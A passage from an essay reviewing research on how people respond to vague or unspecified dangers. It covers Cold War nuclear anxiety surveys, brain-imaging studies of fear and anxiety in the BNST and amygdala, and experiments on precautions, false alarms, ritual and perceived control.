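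It is risky to take the Pittsburgh answers literally. They would mean that people saw about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, and Fiske observed that a cancer patient with those odds would be very upset. More recently, the psychologist Ashley Lytle and the political scientist Kristyn Karl surveyed more than 1,500 Americans, who on average put the odds of a nuclear weapon exploding on American soil at about fifty-fifty, according to the press release *Americans perceive likelihood of nuclear weapons risk as 50/50 tossup* (2020). Yet Lytle and Karl found in *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* that most people did not think about the possibility at all. Some of them may have said "fifty-fifty" because they had no idea.

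It is also hard to tell from rankings how much people care about a danger. Pollsters have traditionally asked for the most important problem facing the country today, which leaves little room for a global, future danger. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) reports a September 2009 test that randomly assigned Americans to one of four versions of the question, with a little over 200 answering each. With the traditional wording, 1% named global warming or the environment and 49% named the economy or unemployment. When asked for the most serious problem facing the world in the future if nobody did anything to stop it, 25% named global warming or the environment and 10% named the economy or unemployment.

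With the new wording, mentions of nuclear weapons rose only from 0% to 2%. A telephone survey that autumn gave a similar result, 0% with the old wording and 3% with the new. A low rank on the standard question can hide a good deal of concern, as it did with the climate, but this method found little hidden concern about nuclear weapons twenty years after the Cold War. These results can't show how people would have answered in 1983, when the arms race was in the news.

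The surveys say more about some of Giddens's reactions than others. Pragmatic acceptance fits the behaviour of the majority, but so does optimism, because a person who trusts deterrence and one who avoids the subject will both go to work as usual. Hamilton and colleagues, in an unpublished 1985 study that Fiske describes, separated people by their outlook and found types rather like his:

- Romanticists thought that human goodness would prevent a war, while deterrentists relied on the weapons. Both resemble his sustained optimists, although the deterrentists admitted to some worry.
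- Hedonists thought a war probable and took it as a reason to enjoy themselves now, as some of his cynical pessimists do.
- Altruistic fatalists thought that nobody could prevent a war and that they should meanwhile do some good in the world. They reported little anxiety, and pragmatic acceptance is probably the closest match.
- Disarmists thought and worried about nuclear war the most. They come nearest to radical engagement.

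Fiske called this evidence preliminary and didn't say how large each group was. The types suggest that not everyone who seemed calm was repressing dread, though the romanticists could have been hiding theirs unusually well.

### The Day After

In November 1983 the television network ABC showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States and its aftermath. Earlier research had found that most people thought of nuclear war in abstract terms, and dozens of research teams used the broadcast to study what happened when millions of them saw a concrete depiction at the same time.

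Fiske concluded that the clearest effect was on salience, by which she meant how often people thought about nuclear war, not how they ranked it against other problems. People thought about it more after the broadcast, but this wore off within several weeks. Those who hadn't watched also thought about it more, so she attributed the increase to the publicity around the film.

People became more pessimistic about food, shelter, medical care and their own chances of survival. Viewers and non-viewers alike reported more hopelessness and less desire to survive a nuclear war. But studies repeatedly found no change in their views on arms control or defence spending, in how likely they thought a war was, or in whether they felt able to influence anything. The White House and Congress did not receive a flood of letters. Some people did call an antinuclear phone line or contact groups such as Physicians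 for Social Responsibility, mainly to ask for information. In 1970, researchers had found that the film *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945* similarly left its audience more anxious without changing their views on policy.

This is roughly what Giddens would predict from his example of the driver who slows down after passing a crash, except that most of the audience did not change even briefly. But the film is a limited test of whether people act once a threat becomes specific, because viewers learned in detail what a nuclear war would do to a town but nothing new about when one might begin or how to stop it. Fiske noted that the film did not deal with policy or with whether political action works. She advised campaigners to combine any frightening message with an action that ordinary people could take and that might make a difference.

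In an experiment for a University of Connecticut dissertation, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, arousing fear on its own made women more active on the issue and men less active.

### Campaigners and shelter builders

Fiske wrote that a tiny fraction of the population thought about nuclear war constantly. Some were antinuclear activists, who wrote to members of Congress or gave money to campaign groups. Others were survivalists, who built shelters, stored food and water, and planned how to get their families out. A fallout shelter is a precaution against a specific threat, but the stored food and water would have been just as useful in a flood.

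Tyler and McGraw compared these groups with the general public in 1983, and Fiske combined their findings with those of later studies:

| | General public | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can citizens help prevent a nuclear war? | Mostly think not | Yes | No |
| Would they survive one? | Mostly think not | No | Yes |
| How likely is one? | Fairly unlikely | Perhaps more likely than the public thinks, though studies disagree | Relatively likely |
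| How much do they worry? | Seldom | More than the public, in some studies | Little |

All three groups faced the same weapons, and none knew when a war might start, so the vagueness of the danger can't explain why some campaigned, some built shelters and most did neither. Their beliefs about what they could achieve explain it better. People who believed that citizens could prevent a nuclear war but that nobody would survive one had a reason to campaign, while those who believed the opposite had a reason to build a shelter. Most Americans believed they could neither prevent a war nor survive it, and it isn't obvious what they should have done.

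Activists also tended to feel in control of their lives, took part in other kinds of politics and had friends and family who supported what they did. Even they thought about nuclear war for only several minutes a day. Survivalists felt that they had little control over their lives, which surprised Fiske. They blamed the danger on historical forces, while activists blamed governments. Survivalists also said they weren't worried. Perhaps having a shelter had reassured them, or perhaps calm people are more likely to build one. A single survey can't separate these explanations, and it can't show whether activists' sense of being effective was a cause or a result of their campaigning.

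In the early 1950s, 68% of Americans thought that the military would protect them completely from an atomic attack or at least prevent heavy damage, but that confidence had gone by the 1980s. According to Robey's (2017) dissertation on nuclear weapons and American citizenship, the argument over whether the state or the citizen was responsible for survival grew more intense as the weapons became more destructive. In both periods, households had less reason to dig shelters than it might seem, at first because they expected the government to protect them and later because they doubted that anything could.

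### Numb, or realistic?

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, used the term psychic numbing for a reduced capacity to feel when facing something overwhelming. In the early 1980s, he and others applied it to the public. They thought people understood that a nuclear war would kill them but had shut off the feelings that should accompany that knowledge. Lifton thought the few who still had vivid visions of the end of the world were sensitive to something the rest had become numb to. Psychic numbing is similar to Giddens's pragmatic acceptance, in which anxiety is buried.

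Fiske was not convinced. She described a friend with cancer who had a one in three chance of dying and believed she could do nothing to change it. The friend admitted she was afraid if anyone asked, but she rarely worried and went on with her normal life. Some people called her brave and others said she was in denial. Fiske compared her to the average American facing nuclear war, and argued that carrying on is not irrational if people are right that their efforts would have no effect. Most Americans do little about any political issue beyond voting, so their inaction on nuclear war needs no special explanation.

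Fiske also thought that psychologists who campaigned against nuclear weapons were prone to false consensus, assuming that everyone else shared their attitudes. A researcher who feels that the matter is urgent may conclude that people who seem unconcerned have suppressed their concern, when they never had any. She repeated the warning in her review *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987).

When people told themselves "there's nothing that I as an individual can do", Giddens regarded this as a psychological prop against the deep anxiety that he believed nuclear weapons must produce in virtually everyone. Fiske thought it might simply be true. Both could be right about different people, but showing that it is a prop requires evidence of the anxiety. Some therapists did report intense fear in clinical interviews. However, Fiske pointed out that people who seek out a therapist known for peace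 activism are not typical, and that nobody had yet interviewed a representative sample in the same depth.

There is some evidence that avoidance matters. The Connecticut dissertation found that people's intentions to act depended directly on denial as well as on their sense of power over political events. In another dissertation, *The possibility of nuclear war*, the feelings of 67 women and 49 men seemed to depend partly on how probable they thought a war was and on whether they believed that citizens' efforts could work, although the sample was small and unusually well educated. "Nuclear anxiety" may also have been two things. According to Powell's master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Diamond and Bachman analysed surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984 and separated nuclear concern, or frequent worry about a war, from nuclear despair, the expectation of annihilation.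 The two showed different patterns of response.

Overall, the evidence favours Fiske's explanation, since believing that political action works helps to predict who acted, whereas numbing is hard to tell apart from a lack of interest. But some people may decide that political action is useless because they don't want to spend their evenings at meetings. Later research has not settled the matter. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) mapped 256 articles published since the end of the Cold War and found that the field had made only limited progress beyond scattered, one-off studies.

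### Was nuclear war a diffuse threat?

The threat of nuclear war was specific in most respects. Only the date and the trigger were unknown, and people could guess that large cities and military bases would be targets. But they had no remedy that they trusted. Most Americans kept to their routines, and the lack of a remedy explains this at least as easily as the lack of a date. The Cold War is therefore poor evidence that vagueness makes people carry on as usual.

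Specific crises quickly drew people's attention to the threat of war, but they lost interest once the crisis passed. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, a study of opinion polls, found that more people expected a war after the Korean War began in 1950, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The share of Americans who named something in foreign affairs as the country's most important problem rose from 35% in August 1962 to 72% in November, after the Cuban missile crisis in October. By September 1963, only 3% named Cuba. These figures do not show that people took precautions. War was also more likely during a crisis, so people were not responding only to the threat becoming more specific.

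Fallout from weapons tests was a more specific danger than war itself. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes how it turned up in rain, wheat and milk in the 1950s. A parent could worry about a particular glass of milk, and campaigners could demand an end to the tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Boyer calls the period from then until 1980 a move from activism to apathy, though the superpowers kept their weapons throughout. This fits the idea that people act against a danger they can locate and lose interest in one they can't, but the treaty may also have persuaded them that governments had the problem under control.

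The protests of the early 1980s fit the idea less well. The danger still had no date, and nobody was finding fresh American or Soviet fallout in milk, yet the freeze won broad support and a committed minority worked for it. Governments without nuclear weapons have since also acted without waiting for a particular crisis. Kause and colleagues report that 122 of them agreed in 2017 on a treaty banning the weapons, and that 74 states have ratified it. These governments were concerned partly about what a war between other countries would do to their own people.

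## Are fear and anxiety separate in the brain?

Giddens took his distinction between fear and anxiety from psychoanalysis. For years, many neuroscientists thought they had found a similar distinction in the brain, in two small neighbouring regions, one for fear and one for anxiety. Large brain-imaging studies have since made a strict division between these regions hard to defend. But those studies varied the timing of a known threat and did not test threats with no identifiable object.

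### The two-region hypothesis

The amygdala is a cluster of nuclei deep in the brain. One of them, the central amygdala, helps trigger bodily reactions to danger, such as freezing. The bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST) is nearby. The neuroscientist Michael Davis and his colleague Walker proposed that the central amygdala produces a brief response to an explicit threat, and the BNST a sustained response to an uncertain one. Knight and Depue (2019), in *New Frontiers in Anxiety Research*, call the brief response fear and the sustained one anxiety. They use "diffuse" for threats such as a brightly lit open space, which makes a rat uneasy although there is no single thing to run from.

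Davis and his colleagues thought that the two regions interacted. In their 2010 version of the model, which Pedersen, Muftuler and Larson (2019) describe in *A high-resolution fMRI investigation of BNST and centromedial amygdala activity*, a prolonged or unpredictable threat leads the central amygdala to excite the BNST, which then takes over and inhibits the central amygdala. By contrast, the US National Institute of Mental Health's research framework lists "Acute Threat" and "Potential Threat" as separate systems. In *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments*, Cornwell, Didier and colleagues (2025) interpret the framework as assigning acute threat to the central amygdala and potential threat to the BNST.

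The case for two systems began with experiments on rats. A sudden loud noise makes a rat jump, and it jumps harder when it is already on edge, either from a brief signal it has learned to associate with a shock or from being left in bright light. Damage to the amygdala weakens the effect of the learned signal but not of the bright light, while damage to the BNST does the opposite. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is stronger evidence than damage to one region could provide, because it rules out the possibility that one response is simply easier to disrupt.

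However, the bright light lasts much longer than the learned signal and is also a poorer guide to when something bad will happen. To find out which difference matters, Goode, Ressler and colleagues (2019), in *Bed nucleus of the stria terminalis regulates fear to unpredictable threat signals*, played rats a ten-second tone either just before or just after a foot shock. A tone before the shock signalled that it was about to come, while a tone after it was a poor guide to when the next one would arrive. The following day, they temporarily silenced the BNST with a drug and played the tone again in a new place.

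With the BNST silenced, rats froze less to the tone that had followed the shock, but just as much to the tone that had preceded it. Silencing the BNST also reduced freezing in a second experiment, in which shocks came at random times after the tone. In a third, the tone predicted when the shock would come but not how strong it would be, and silencing the BNST did not eliminate freezing. This suggests that the BNST matters most when an animal doesn't know when the shock will come. The duration of the response can't explain the results, because freezing was less sustained for the tone that had followed the shock, even though that freezing depended on the BNST. The groups were small, though, with four to thirteen rats each in the first experiment.

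The rodent evidence has wider problems. *The bed nucleus of the stria terminalis in threat detection* (Sherman, Thomas and Cahill, 2022) reviewed 173 studies and found that researchers used many different tasks to measure "anxiety-like" behaviour, and that only 28% included both sexes. Including both could matter a good deal, because in *Sex Differences in BNST and Amygdala Activation* (Urien and Bauer, 2022), the BNST was involved when male rats showed fear of a place where they had been shocked, but not when females did.

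### Early studies in people

The first human studies seemed to agree with the rat experiments. Alvarez and colleagues, whose work Knight and Depue describe, showed people in a brain scanner a virtual restaurant, casino and bank. In one, a tone always came before an electric shock, in another the shocks came without warning, and in the third there were none. Activity in the amygdala rose briefly when people entered either place with shocks, but activity in the BNST was sustained only in the place with unpredictable shocks. In another study, people watched a line move up and down, believing they would later get a shock for each time it crossed a threshold. The BNST responded strongly and the amygdala hardly at all.

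Later studies only partly supported the hypothesis. Pedersen and colleagues used a high-resolution scanner to test 28 people on a version of an influential 2013 task, in which unpleasant pictures appeared at either predictable or unpredictable moments. As the hypothesis predicts, the BNST responded more to a whole series of unpleasant pictures than to each picture as it appeared. But neither the BNST nor the amygdala responded differently when people knew when the next picture was coming. *Impact of NPSR1 gene variation on the neural correlates of phasic and sustained fear*, a study of people with spider phobia, found more amygdala activity in the brief condition, as expected, but no extra BNST activity in the sustained one.

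Part of the difficulty was that most of these studies were small, and the BNST is hard to pick out on a scan. Testing whether the two regions differ requires many participants and a task that varies only what they know about when the threat will come.

### Waiting for a shock

Researchers at the University of Maryland designed such a task, the Maryland Threat Countdown. Before the scan, staff attach electrodes to two of the participant's fingers and adjust the voltage until the shock is as unpleasant as the person will tolerate. They also explain exactly how the task works. In the scanner, the participant watches numbers on a screen. The background colour shows whether the wait will end in something unpleasant.

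| Type of trial | Numbers on the screen | Length of the wait | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain threat | Count down from 30 to 1 | 18.75 seconds | Shock, gruesome photograph and a sound such as a scream |
| Uncertain threat | Random, from 1 to 45 | 8.75 to 30 seconds, 18.75 on average | The same |
| Certain safety | Count down from 30 to 1 | 18.75 seconds | Barely noticeable pulse, harmless photograph and sound |
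| Uncertain safety | Random, from 1 to 45 | 8.75 to 30 seconds, 18.75 on average | The same as certain safety |

Each person goes through 18 trials of every type. Every threat trial has the unpleasant ending, and the participant can't prevent it. Participants occasionally rate how much fear or anxiety they felt during the last wait, from 1 to 4. Sensors measure how much they sweat, and the scanner records changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of which parts of the brain are active. The safety trials let researchers subtract the effects of just looking at numbers and waiting for something to happen.

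Cornwell and colleagues analysed scans of 220 first-year students who had done this task. Both kinds of threat activated overlapping regions, including the BNST, the part of the amygdala around its central nucleus, the brainstem and several areas of the cortex. Activity stayed raised throughout the wait when people didn't know when the shock would come, but when they could count down to it, activity in the BNST and central amygdala dipped midway through the wait and surged in the last few seconds.

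The central amygdala and the BNST both showed surges and steady activity, and their responses followed the same course. A strict division would predict surges in the central amygdala and steady activity in the BNST. Cornwell and colleagues also estimated people's distress from moment to moment, using a pattern of brain activity that other researchers had linked to unpleasant feelings. Estimated distress followed a similar course, with hardly any sign of it midway through the countdown to a shock that was sure to come. Knowing exactly when a threat will come may therefore give people a respite that they don't get when the timing is uncertain.

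### The 2025 mega-analysis

*Fear, anxiety, and the extended amygdala* (Didier, Grogans and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, is a mega-analysis of 295 adults who had taken the countdown task. A mega-analysis pools the raw data from several studies and processes all of it in the same way, whereas an ordinary meta-analysis combines their published results. Of the 295 adults, 75 were smokers from the local community and 220 were first-year students, apparently the same ones as in the earlier study, so the mega-analysis isn't an independent check on that study.

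People reported more distress, and sweated more, when they didn't know when the shock would come. Their reported distress was about 0.7 standard deviations higher, which is a fairly large difference. But neither the BNST nor the central amygdala responded clearly differently to the two kinds of threat. The BNST was more active than the central amygdala during both. Some areas at the front of the brain responded more to uncertain threat, perhaps because people were more distressed or because they had no countdown to help them keep track.

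The most important test was whether uncertainty affected the two regions differently. The difference was tiny, at 0.02 standard deviations. It was in the direction that the two-region hypothesis predicts in 49.5% of participants, about what would be expected by chance.

Failing to find a difference isn't the same as showing that there is none, since a study may be too small to detect it. Didier and colleagues therefore calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

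Bayes factor = (probability of the data if uncertainty affects the regions differently) ÷ (probability of the data if it affects them alike)

The Bayes factor for a difference between the two regions was 0.07, where values above 1 favour a difference and values below 1 count against it. The data were therefore about 14 times (1 ÷ 0.07) more probable if uncertainty affected both regions alike than if it affected them differently.

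Only someone who thought beforehand that the two hypotheses were equally likely should now put the odds at 14 to 1 against a difference. A neuroscientist impressed by the rat experiments might have started at 4 to 1 in favour of a difference. They would divide 14 by 4 and end up at about 3.5 to 1 against it.

The Bayes factor also depends on how big a difference the hypothesis predicts. Didier and colleagues used a conventional assumption that gives half the probability to differences bigger than about 0.7 standard deviations. Their result is therefore strong evidence against a large difference, but a very small one could still exist. They calculated that their sample would usually have detected a difference of 0.16 standard deviations.

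Together, the two analyses are strong evidence against the strict version of the hypothesis, at least for this task. The mega-analysis averages activity over the whole wait, so it could have missed a difference in timing between the regions, but Cornwell and colleagues looked for such a difference and didn't find one.

The scan results do not overturn the results from rats. A scan shows that a region is active, whereas silencing the region shows whether an animal needs it. The BNST could be active under both kinds of threat but essential under only one. The central amygdala and the BNST also contain many types of cell, whose activity a scan blends together. *Distinctive Regulation of Emotional Behaviors and Fear-Related Gene Expression Responses* reports an animal experiment that blocked signals from one type of neuron in each region. Blocking them in the central amygdala affected fear-related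 behaviour, and blocking them in the BNST affected anxiety-related behaviour. Scans of living people may not be able to settle whether fear and anxiety are separate in the brain. Brandstetter, Bludau and colleagues (2026), in *Organization, fine structure, and stereotaxic maps of the human Bed nucleus*, examined sections of ten human brains and identified four subdivisions of the BNST, none of which routine scans can show.

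Researchers can also now alter activity deep in the brains of healthy volunteers. *The human amygdala in threat learning and extinction* (Meijer, Carpino and colleagues, 2026) used ultrasound aimed at the amygdala to provide causal evidence that this region helps people learn which signals predict a threat. If ultrasound can reach the BNST accurately enough, an experiment could test whether people need that region to respond to uncertain threats, certain ones or both.

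### Unknown time and unknown danger

Participants in an uncertain-threat trial know that within half a minute they will get an electric shock to two particular fingers, along with a nasty picture and sound. The only thing they don't know is the exact second. Giddens defined fear by its definite object, so for him this would be fear as much as the countdown from 30 would. It is closer to the threat of nuclear war, where the main unknown was the date, than to Disease X.

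Laboratories often use the words differently. In *The relationship between dlPFC activity during unpredictable threat and CO2-induced panic symptoms*, for example, fear meant the response to a signal when shocks were predictable, and anxiety meant the response when the same kind of shock was unpredictable.

These experiments therefore neither confirm nor refute Giddens. A perfect division of function between the two regions would have shown only that the brain treats known and unknown times differently. The failure of the strict division doesn't show that fear and anxiety are the same in his sense, since one circuit can produce more than one state, just as people use the same visual system to see a dog and a bus.

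The experiments show that not telling people when a threat will come, while keeping everything else about it the same, makes the wait more distressing and the response last longer. The longest wait was 30 seconds, so this may not hold for a danger that people live with for decades. The experiments also don't show what people would do about a threat, because participants could only lie still.

### Leaving the threat unnamed

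In *Threat visibility modulates the defensive brain circuit underlying fear and anxiety*, Rigoli, Ewbank and colleagues (2016) compared visible and hidden threats in a computer task. Hidden threats produced more activity in regions including the amygdala, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the amygdala specialises in explicit danger. But participants knew what the hidden threat was, so the study didn't test how the brain responds to a threat that people can't identify.

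McCall, Schofield and colleagues (2022) came closer to studying a threat with no identifiable source in *The underwood project*. They built a virtual underground laboratory and told participants that something had gone wrong there, but not what. For about ten minutes, participants searched for keys in dark rooms, where they heard footsteps and came across bones, bloodstains and a moving shadow. The 140 participants rated the experience, on average, 65 out of 100 for "creepy", 59 for "unpredictable" and 53 for "frightening". Their heart rates rose in the dark rooms and had returned to about their starting level by the exit.

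Afterwards, participants tried to recall the introduction. Those who had found the place more unpredictable were more likely to "remember" sinister statements that weren't in the introduction, such as a report of screams from the building. McCall and colleagues had suspected that people would imagine what might be going on and later mistake this for something they had heard. The result fits that idea, but doesn't show that the vagueness of the threat caused the false memories, because no group explored the same rooms knowing what was there. The researchers also didn't scan participants' brains.

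McCall and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Blanchard and colleagues, who asked people what they would do first in various threatening situations. The more ambiguous the situation, such as waking at night to what might have been a suspicious noise, the more often people chose to investigate. This finding is hard to reconcile with Giddens's remark that anxiety tends to paralyse action. However, the participants only imagined the noise, and a noise gives people a specific place to investigate.

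A better test would use the countdown task but also vary whether participants know what the threat is. Half of them would experience several unpleasant events beforehand, perhaps a shock, a foul smell and a blast of cold air, and the screen would then show which one was coming. The other half would experience none of these beforehand and would be told only that something unpleasant was coming. In each half, some people would see an orderly countdown and others random numbers. Because an event is no longer unknown once it has happened, each participant could complete only a few trials, so researchers would need many participants.

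Researchers would also have to ask participants how bad they expected the event to be. Someone might imagine something far worse than a shock, or reason that a university wouldn't do anything too terrible to them. If the lack of an object matters in itself, people counting down to an unnamed event should respond differently from people counting down to a named one they expect to be just as unpleasant. If only the timing matters, the two groups should respond alike.

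## Why does an unspecified danger produce general precautions?

Some people respond to an unspecified danger by filling a cupboard with food. Giddens's account of anxiety and the brain-scanning experiments cannot explain this behavior, but several psychological theories address how people respond to a danger that is only possible. Researchers developed these theories mostly with germs, predators and bad harvests in mind, so applying them to larger catastrophes takes some care.

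### An alarm that only action turns off

A deer that catches an odd scent stops eating and looks around. If it sees no wolf, it has learned very little, because a wolf could still be hiding. It can't wait for a sign that the danger has passed, because one may never come. Szechtman and Woody (2004), in *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder as a Disturbance of Security Motivation*, proposed that animals and people have a brain system for such cases, which they called the security motivation system. Weak signs of possible danger set off a lasting wariness, which leads to checking, washing or some other precaution, and the act of taking the precaution ends the wariness.

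Szechtman and Woody wanted to explain obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people may repeatedly wash their hands or check a lock while knowing this is excessive. They thought that finishing a precaution normally produces a "feeling of knowing" that the job is done, and that people with OCD don't get this feeling. Other psychologists objected that the theory left parts of the disorder unexplained. Part of Woody and Szechtman's (2005) reply discussed whether the problem lies in starting the alarm or in stopping it.

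*The psychology of potential threat* (Hinds, Woody and colleagues, 2010) tested the theory on 76 people, using a bin of clean nappies made to seem dirty with water, ammonia, yellow food colouring, chocolate and baby oil. The experimenters told participants only that they would touch something that might or might not be contaminated. Each participant moved one hand around for two minutes in either the nappies or a bin of clean packing foam. Some then washed their hands for 30 seconds, while others made the same movements without water.

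The researchers gauged how alarmed people were by measuring how much each person's heart rate varied with their breathing, because this variation shrinks when the body prepares for a possible threat. It shrank in the people who had touched the nappies and returned to normal in those who then washed. In those who had only mimed washing, it stayed low until the researchers let them wash properly.

In a second experiment, the alarm faded very slowly over about twenty minutes when people couldn't wash. In a third, clear information that there was no danger did little to calm them. *A biological security motivation system for potential threats* (Woody and Szechtman, 2013) also describes a later study in which people with OCD reacted to signs of contamination about as strongly as the other participants. A period of washing returned the others to normal but had no significant effect on the people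 with OCD, which supports the idea that they have trouble stopping the alarm.

Washing removes germs, so people in the first experiment may have calmed down because they thought the danger had gone, not because they had acted. The third experiment is evidence against this explanation, because telling people there was no danger did not calm them as much as washing did. But they may not have fully believed the experimenters.

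Woody and Szechtman suggested that the details of a precaution may make little difference to the system, as long as people do something. They gave the example of inspecting every airline passenger's shoes after one man tried to set off a bomb in his. This may have calmed officials and the public, although the next attacker could hide a bomb somewhere else. Yet pretending to wash didn't calm anyone who had touched the nappies. People apparently need to do something they think could work, which would help explain why those worried about disasters buy food instead of just pacing.

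Woody and Szechtman also speculated that officials who never carry out precautions themselves might not get the signal to stop. They pointed to the American court that oversees surveillance, which approved 20,909 requests between 2001 and 2013 and refused 10. This is weak evidence, because the court would also approve nearly every request if government lawyers brought only strong cases.

### When the danger is too abstract

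The experiment's results don't show that people take precautions against a danger that nobody can describe, because a dirty nappy is a specific threat with a known cause and location and an obvious remedy. The participants didn't know whether there were germs on their hands, but they knew exactly what to do if there were.

Woody and Szechtman doubted that an abstract danger would set off the system at all. They thought that it reacts to concrete, surprising changes, such as news of a terrorist attack, even a distant one, and hardly reacts to something as slow and abstract as global warming. They suggested that this is why many people see global warming as an academic or merely political issue. They hoped that films and paintings might supply the missing emotion.

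If this is right, people who have only heard that a catastrophe is possible will feel very little and carry on as usual, while those who have also seen a concrete sign of trouble, such as empty supermarket shelves, will feel uneasy and want to do something. If they can't say what the danger is, they can only take general precautions. Storing food is a natural choice, and Hinds and colleagues included the loss of food among the dangers that the system handles, alongside predators and disease.

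### Why most alarms are false

A system that reacts to such weak signs will usually raise false alarms. Nesse (2018) explained in *The smoke detector principle* why this can still be the best design. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they make toast because one that failed to go off during a fire would be far worse. The same reasoning applies to bodily defences such as vomiting, coughing and panic, which do little harm compared with the harm they sometimes prevent.

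Suppose a precaution costs 1 and completely prevents a harm of 100. Without it, the expected loss is the probability of the danger multiplied by 100. The precaution pays when that loss is greater than 1, so the rule is:

Take the precaution if: probability of danger > cost of precaution ÷ harm prevented

In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%. If the animal hears 1,000 noises, each with a 2% chance of being a lion, running every time uses 100,000 calories. Never running leads to an average of 20 attacks, equivalent to losing 200,000 calories. The animal should therefore run every time, even though about 980 of the 1,000 alarms would be false.

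Nesse wrote that 99% of responses would be false alarms. This is true of noises right at the threshold, but the proportion would be lower if the animal also heard louder noises that were more likely to be lions. Better information also reduces false alarms, because it helps the animal tell a lion from the wind. The calculation also assumes the precaution works perfectly. If it prevented only half the harm, the threshold would double to 2%.

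Comparing expected benefit with cost helps to explain the appeal of precautions that work against many dangers. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten unrelated dangers, each with a 0.3% chance of happening and each causing a harm of 100. A store of food that costs 1 would prevent half of the harm from any of them. Its expected benefit against one danger is 0.003 × 50 = 0.15, which is less than its cost. Against all ten, the expected benefit is 1.5, so the food is worth buying. A person can therefore sensibly prepare for disaster while thinking each particular disaster too unlikely to prepare for.

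People can easily forget the harm a precaution may do when the danger is frightening. Woody and Szechtman mention the "one-percent doctrine" attributed to Dick Cheney, US Vice President under George W. Bush, which was to treat any real chance of a threat as a certainty when deciding how to respond. By Nesse's rule, a 1% chance justifies a response only if the danger would do more than a hundred times as much harm as the response, and a war, for example, does far more harm than running from a noise.

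Nesse's argument explains why natural selection might favour jumpy animals. It doesn't show that people make these calculations, or that defences that evolved against lions respond sensibly to an unknown pathogen or a failing power grid.

### Does ritual help?

When people have no useful precaution to take, they sometimes do something that looks like one. In *Why Ritualized Behavior?* (2006), the anthropologists Pascal Boyer and Pierre Liénard argued that a hazard-precaution system underlies private compulsions, children's bedtime routines and many religious ceremonies. Woody and Szechtman (2011) treat "hazard-precaution system" as another name for their own system.

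Boyer and Liénard also suggested why ritual might relieve anxiety. Someone washing dishes normally thinks about getting the plates clean, not about each movement. A ritual makes people attend to each small gesture, such as how many times they turn a cup and in which direction. According to *How Does Ritualized Behavior Lower Anxiety?* (2020), they thought this attention fills working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, and leaves no room for anxious thoughts. The relief is temporary, and in the long run the ritual keeps the anxiety going.

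*An Anxious Moment Makes People Clean Obsessively* (Preston, 2015) describes a 2015 experiment in which the anthropologist Martin Lang and his colleagues tested whether anxiety makes people's movements more like a ritual. They sat 62 students in front of a decorative metal object and told half of them that they had three minutes to prepare a speech about it for an art expert. The others only had to think about it. Everyone then wore motion sensors on their wrists while polishing the object with a wet cloth until they thought it was clean. There was no art expert, and nobody had to give the speech.

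The anxious students repeated their movements more and varied them less, and they tended to polish small areas meticulously. UConn Today's *Rinse and Repeat to Remove Anxiety* reported that they also spent longer cleaning, but the researchers found no increase in "redundancy", meaning more actions than the job required. Krátký, Lang and colleagues (2016), in *Anxiety and ritualization*, later considered whether the repetition was ritual or just automatic movement of the sort people make when they aren't paying attention. Boyer and Liénard's theory depends on it being ritual, because a movement that takes no attention can't crowd out anxious thoughts.

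Karl and Fischer tested the theory more directly in *Rituals, repetitiveness and cognitive load*. They stressed some of their 180 students by making them count backwards from 1,033 in steps of 13 for five minutes, starting again after every mistake. Participants then looked at dull photographs, cleaned an object however they liked, memorised a poem, cleaned and memorised at the same time, or followed a scripted cleaning ritual. Memorising the poem didn't help stressed students recover any faster than looking at the photographs, even though it should have left little room for anxious thoughts.

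Stressed students repeated their movements more when they cleaned freely, as in Lang's experiment, but their movements weren't more rigid. This comparison included only 36 people. There was also weak evidence that those who repeated movements more had larger falls in heart rate and in one of two measures of blood pressure. Results that strong would turn up by chance about once in every eleven or twelve tests, and the other measures showed no such link.

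The largest test of whether ritual reduces anxiety found only a small difference between repetitive tasks and other activities. Lang, Krátký and Xygalatas (2022), in *Effects of predictable behavioral patterns on anxiety dynamics*, told 268 students to prepare a speech, which raised their average anxiety from about 12 to 24 on a 100-point scale. For the next three minutes, some followed a dot with their hand as it repeated the same pattern, or repeatedly read out the same verse of an Esperanto poem. Others followed a dot that moved unpredictably, read the same words in a scrambled order, or only watched a blank grid. The students with the repetitive tasks became about 5.5 points less anxious, but the others improved nearly as much, and the difference was small enough to be chance. Among the more anxious half of the students, the repetitive tasks reduced a bodily sign of anxiety more than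 watching the grid did, but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs a separate test.

The evidence that anxiety makes people repetitive is better than the evidence that repetition calms them, although a tracing exercise in a laboratory may be a poor substitute for a prayer that someone has said since childhood. None of these experiments involved an unspecified threat, because the students knew that they faced a speech or a counting task. They were also told to polish the object, so the results don't show that anxious people choose to take precautions.

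### Patterns and enemies

According to compensatory control theory, people who feel they lack control look for order elsewhere. They might see patterns that aren't there, put more trust in God or the government, or blame an enemy for their troubles.

The best-known experiments on pattern perception are in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (2008), by Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky. In one, participants tried to solve puzzles on a computer, and some received random feedback on whether they were right. All of them then looked at grainy pictures, only some of which contained a hidden object. Those who had received random feedback saw objects in the empty pictures more often than the others did. In other experiments, people who lacked control were quicker to see conspiracies and to form superstitions.

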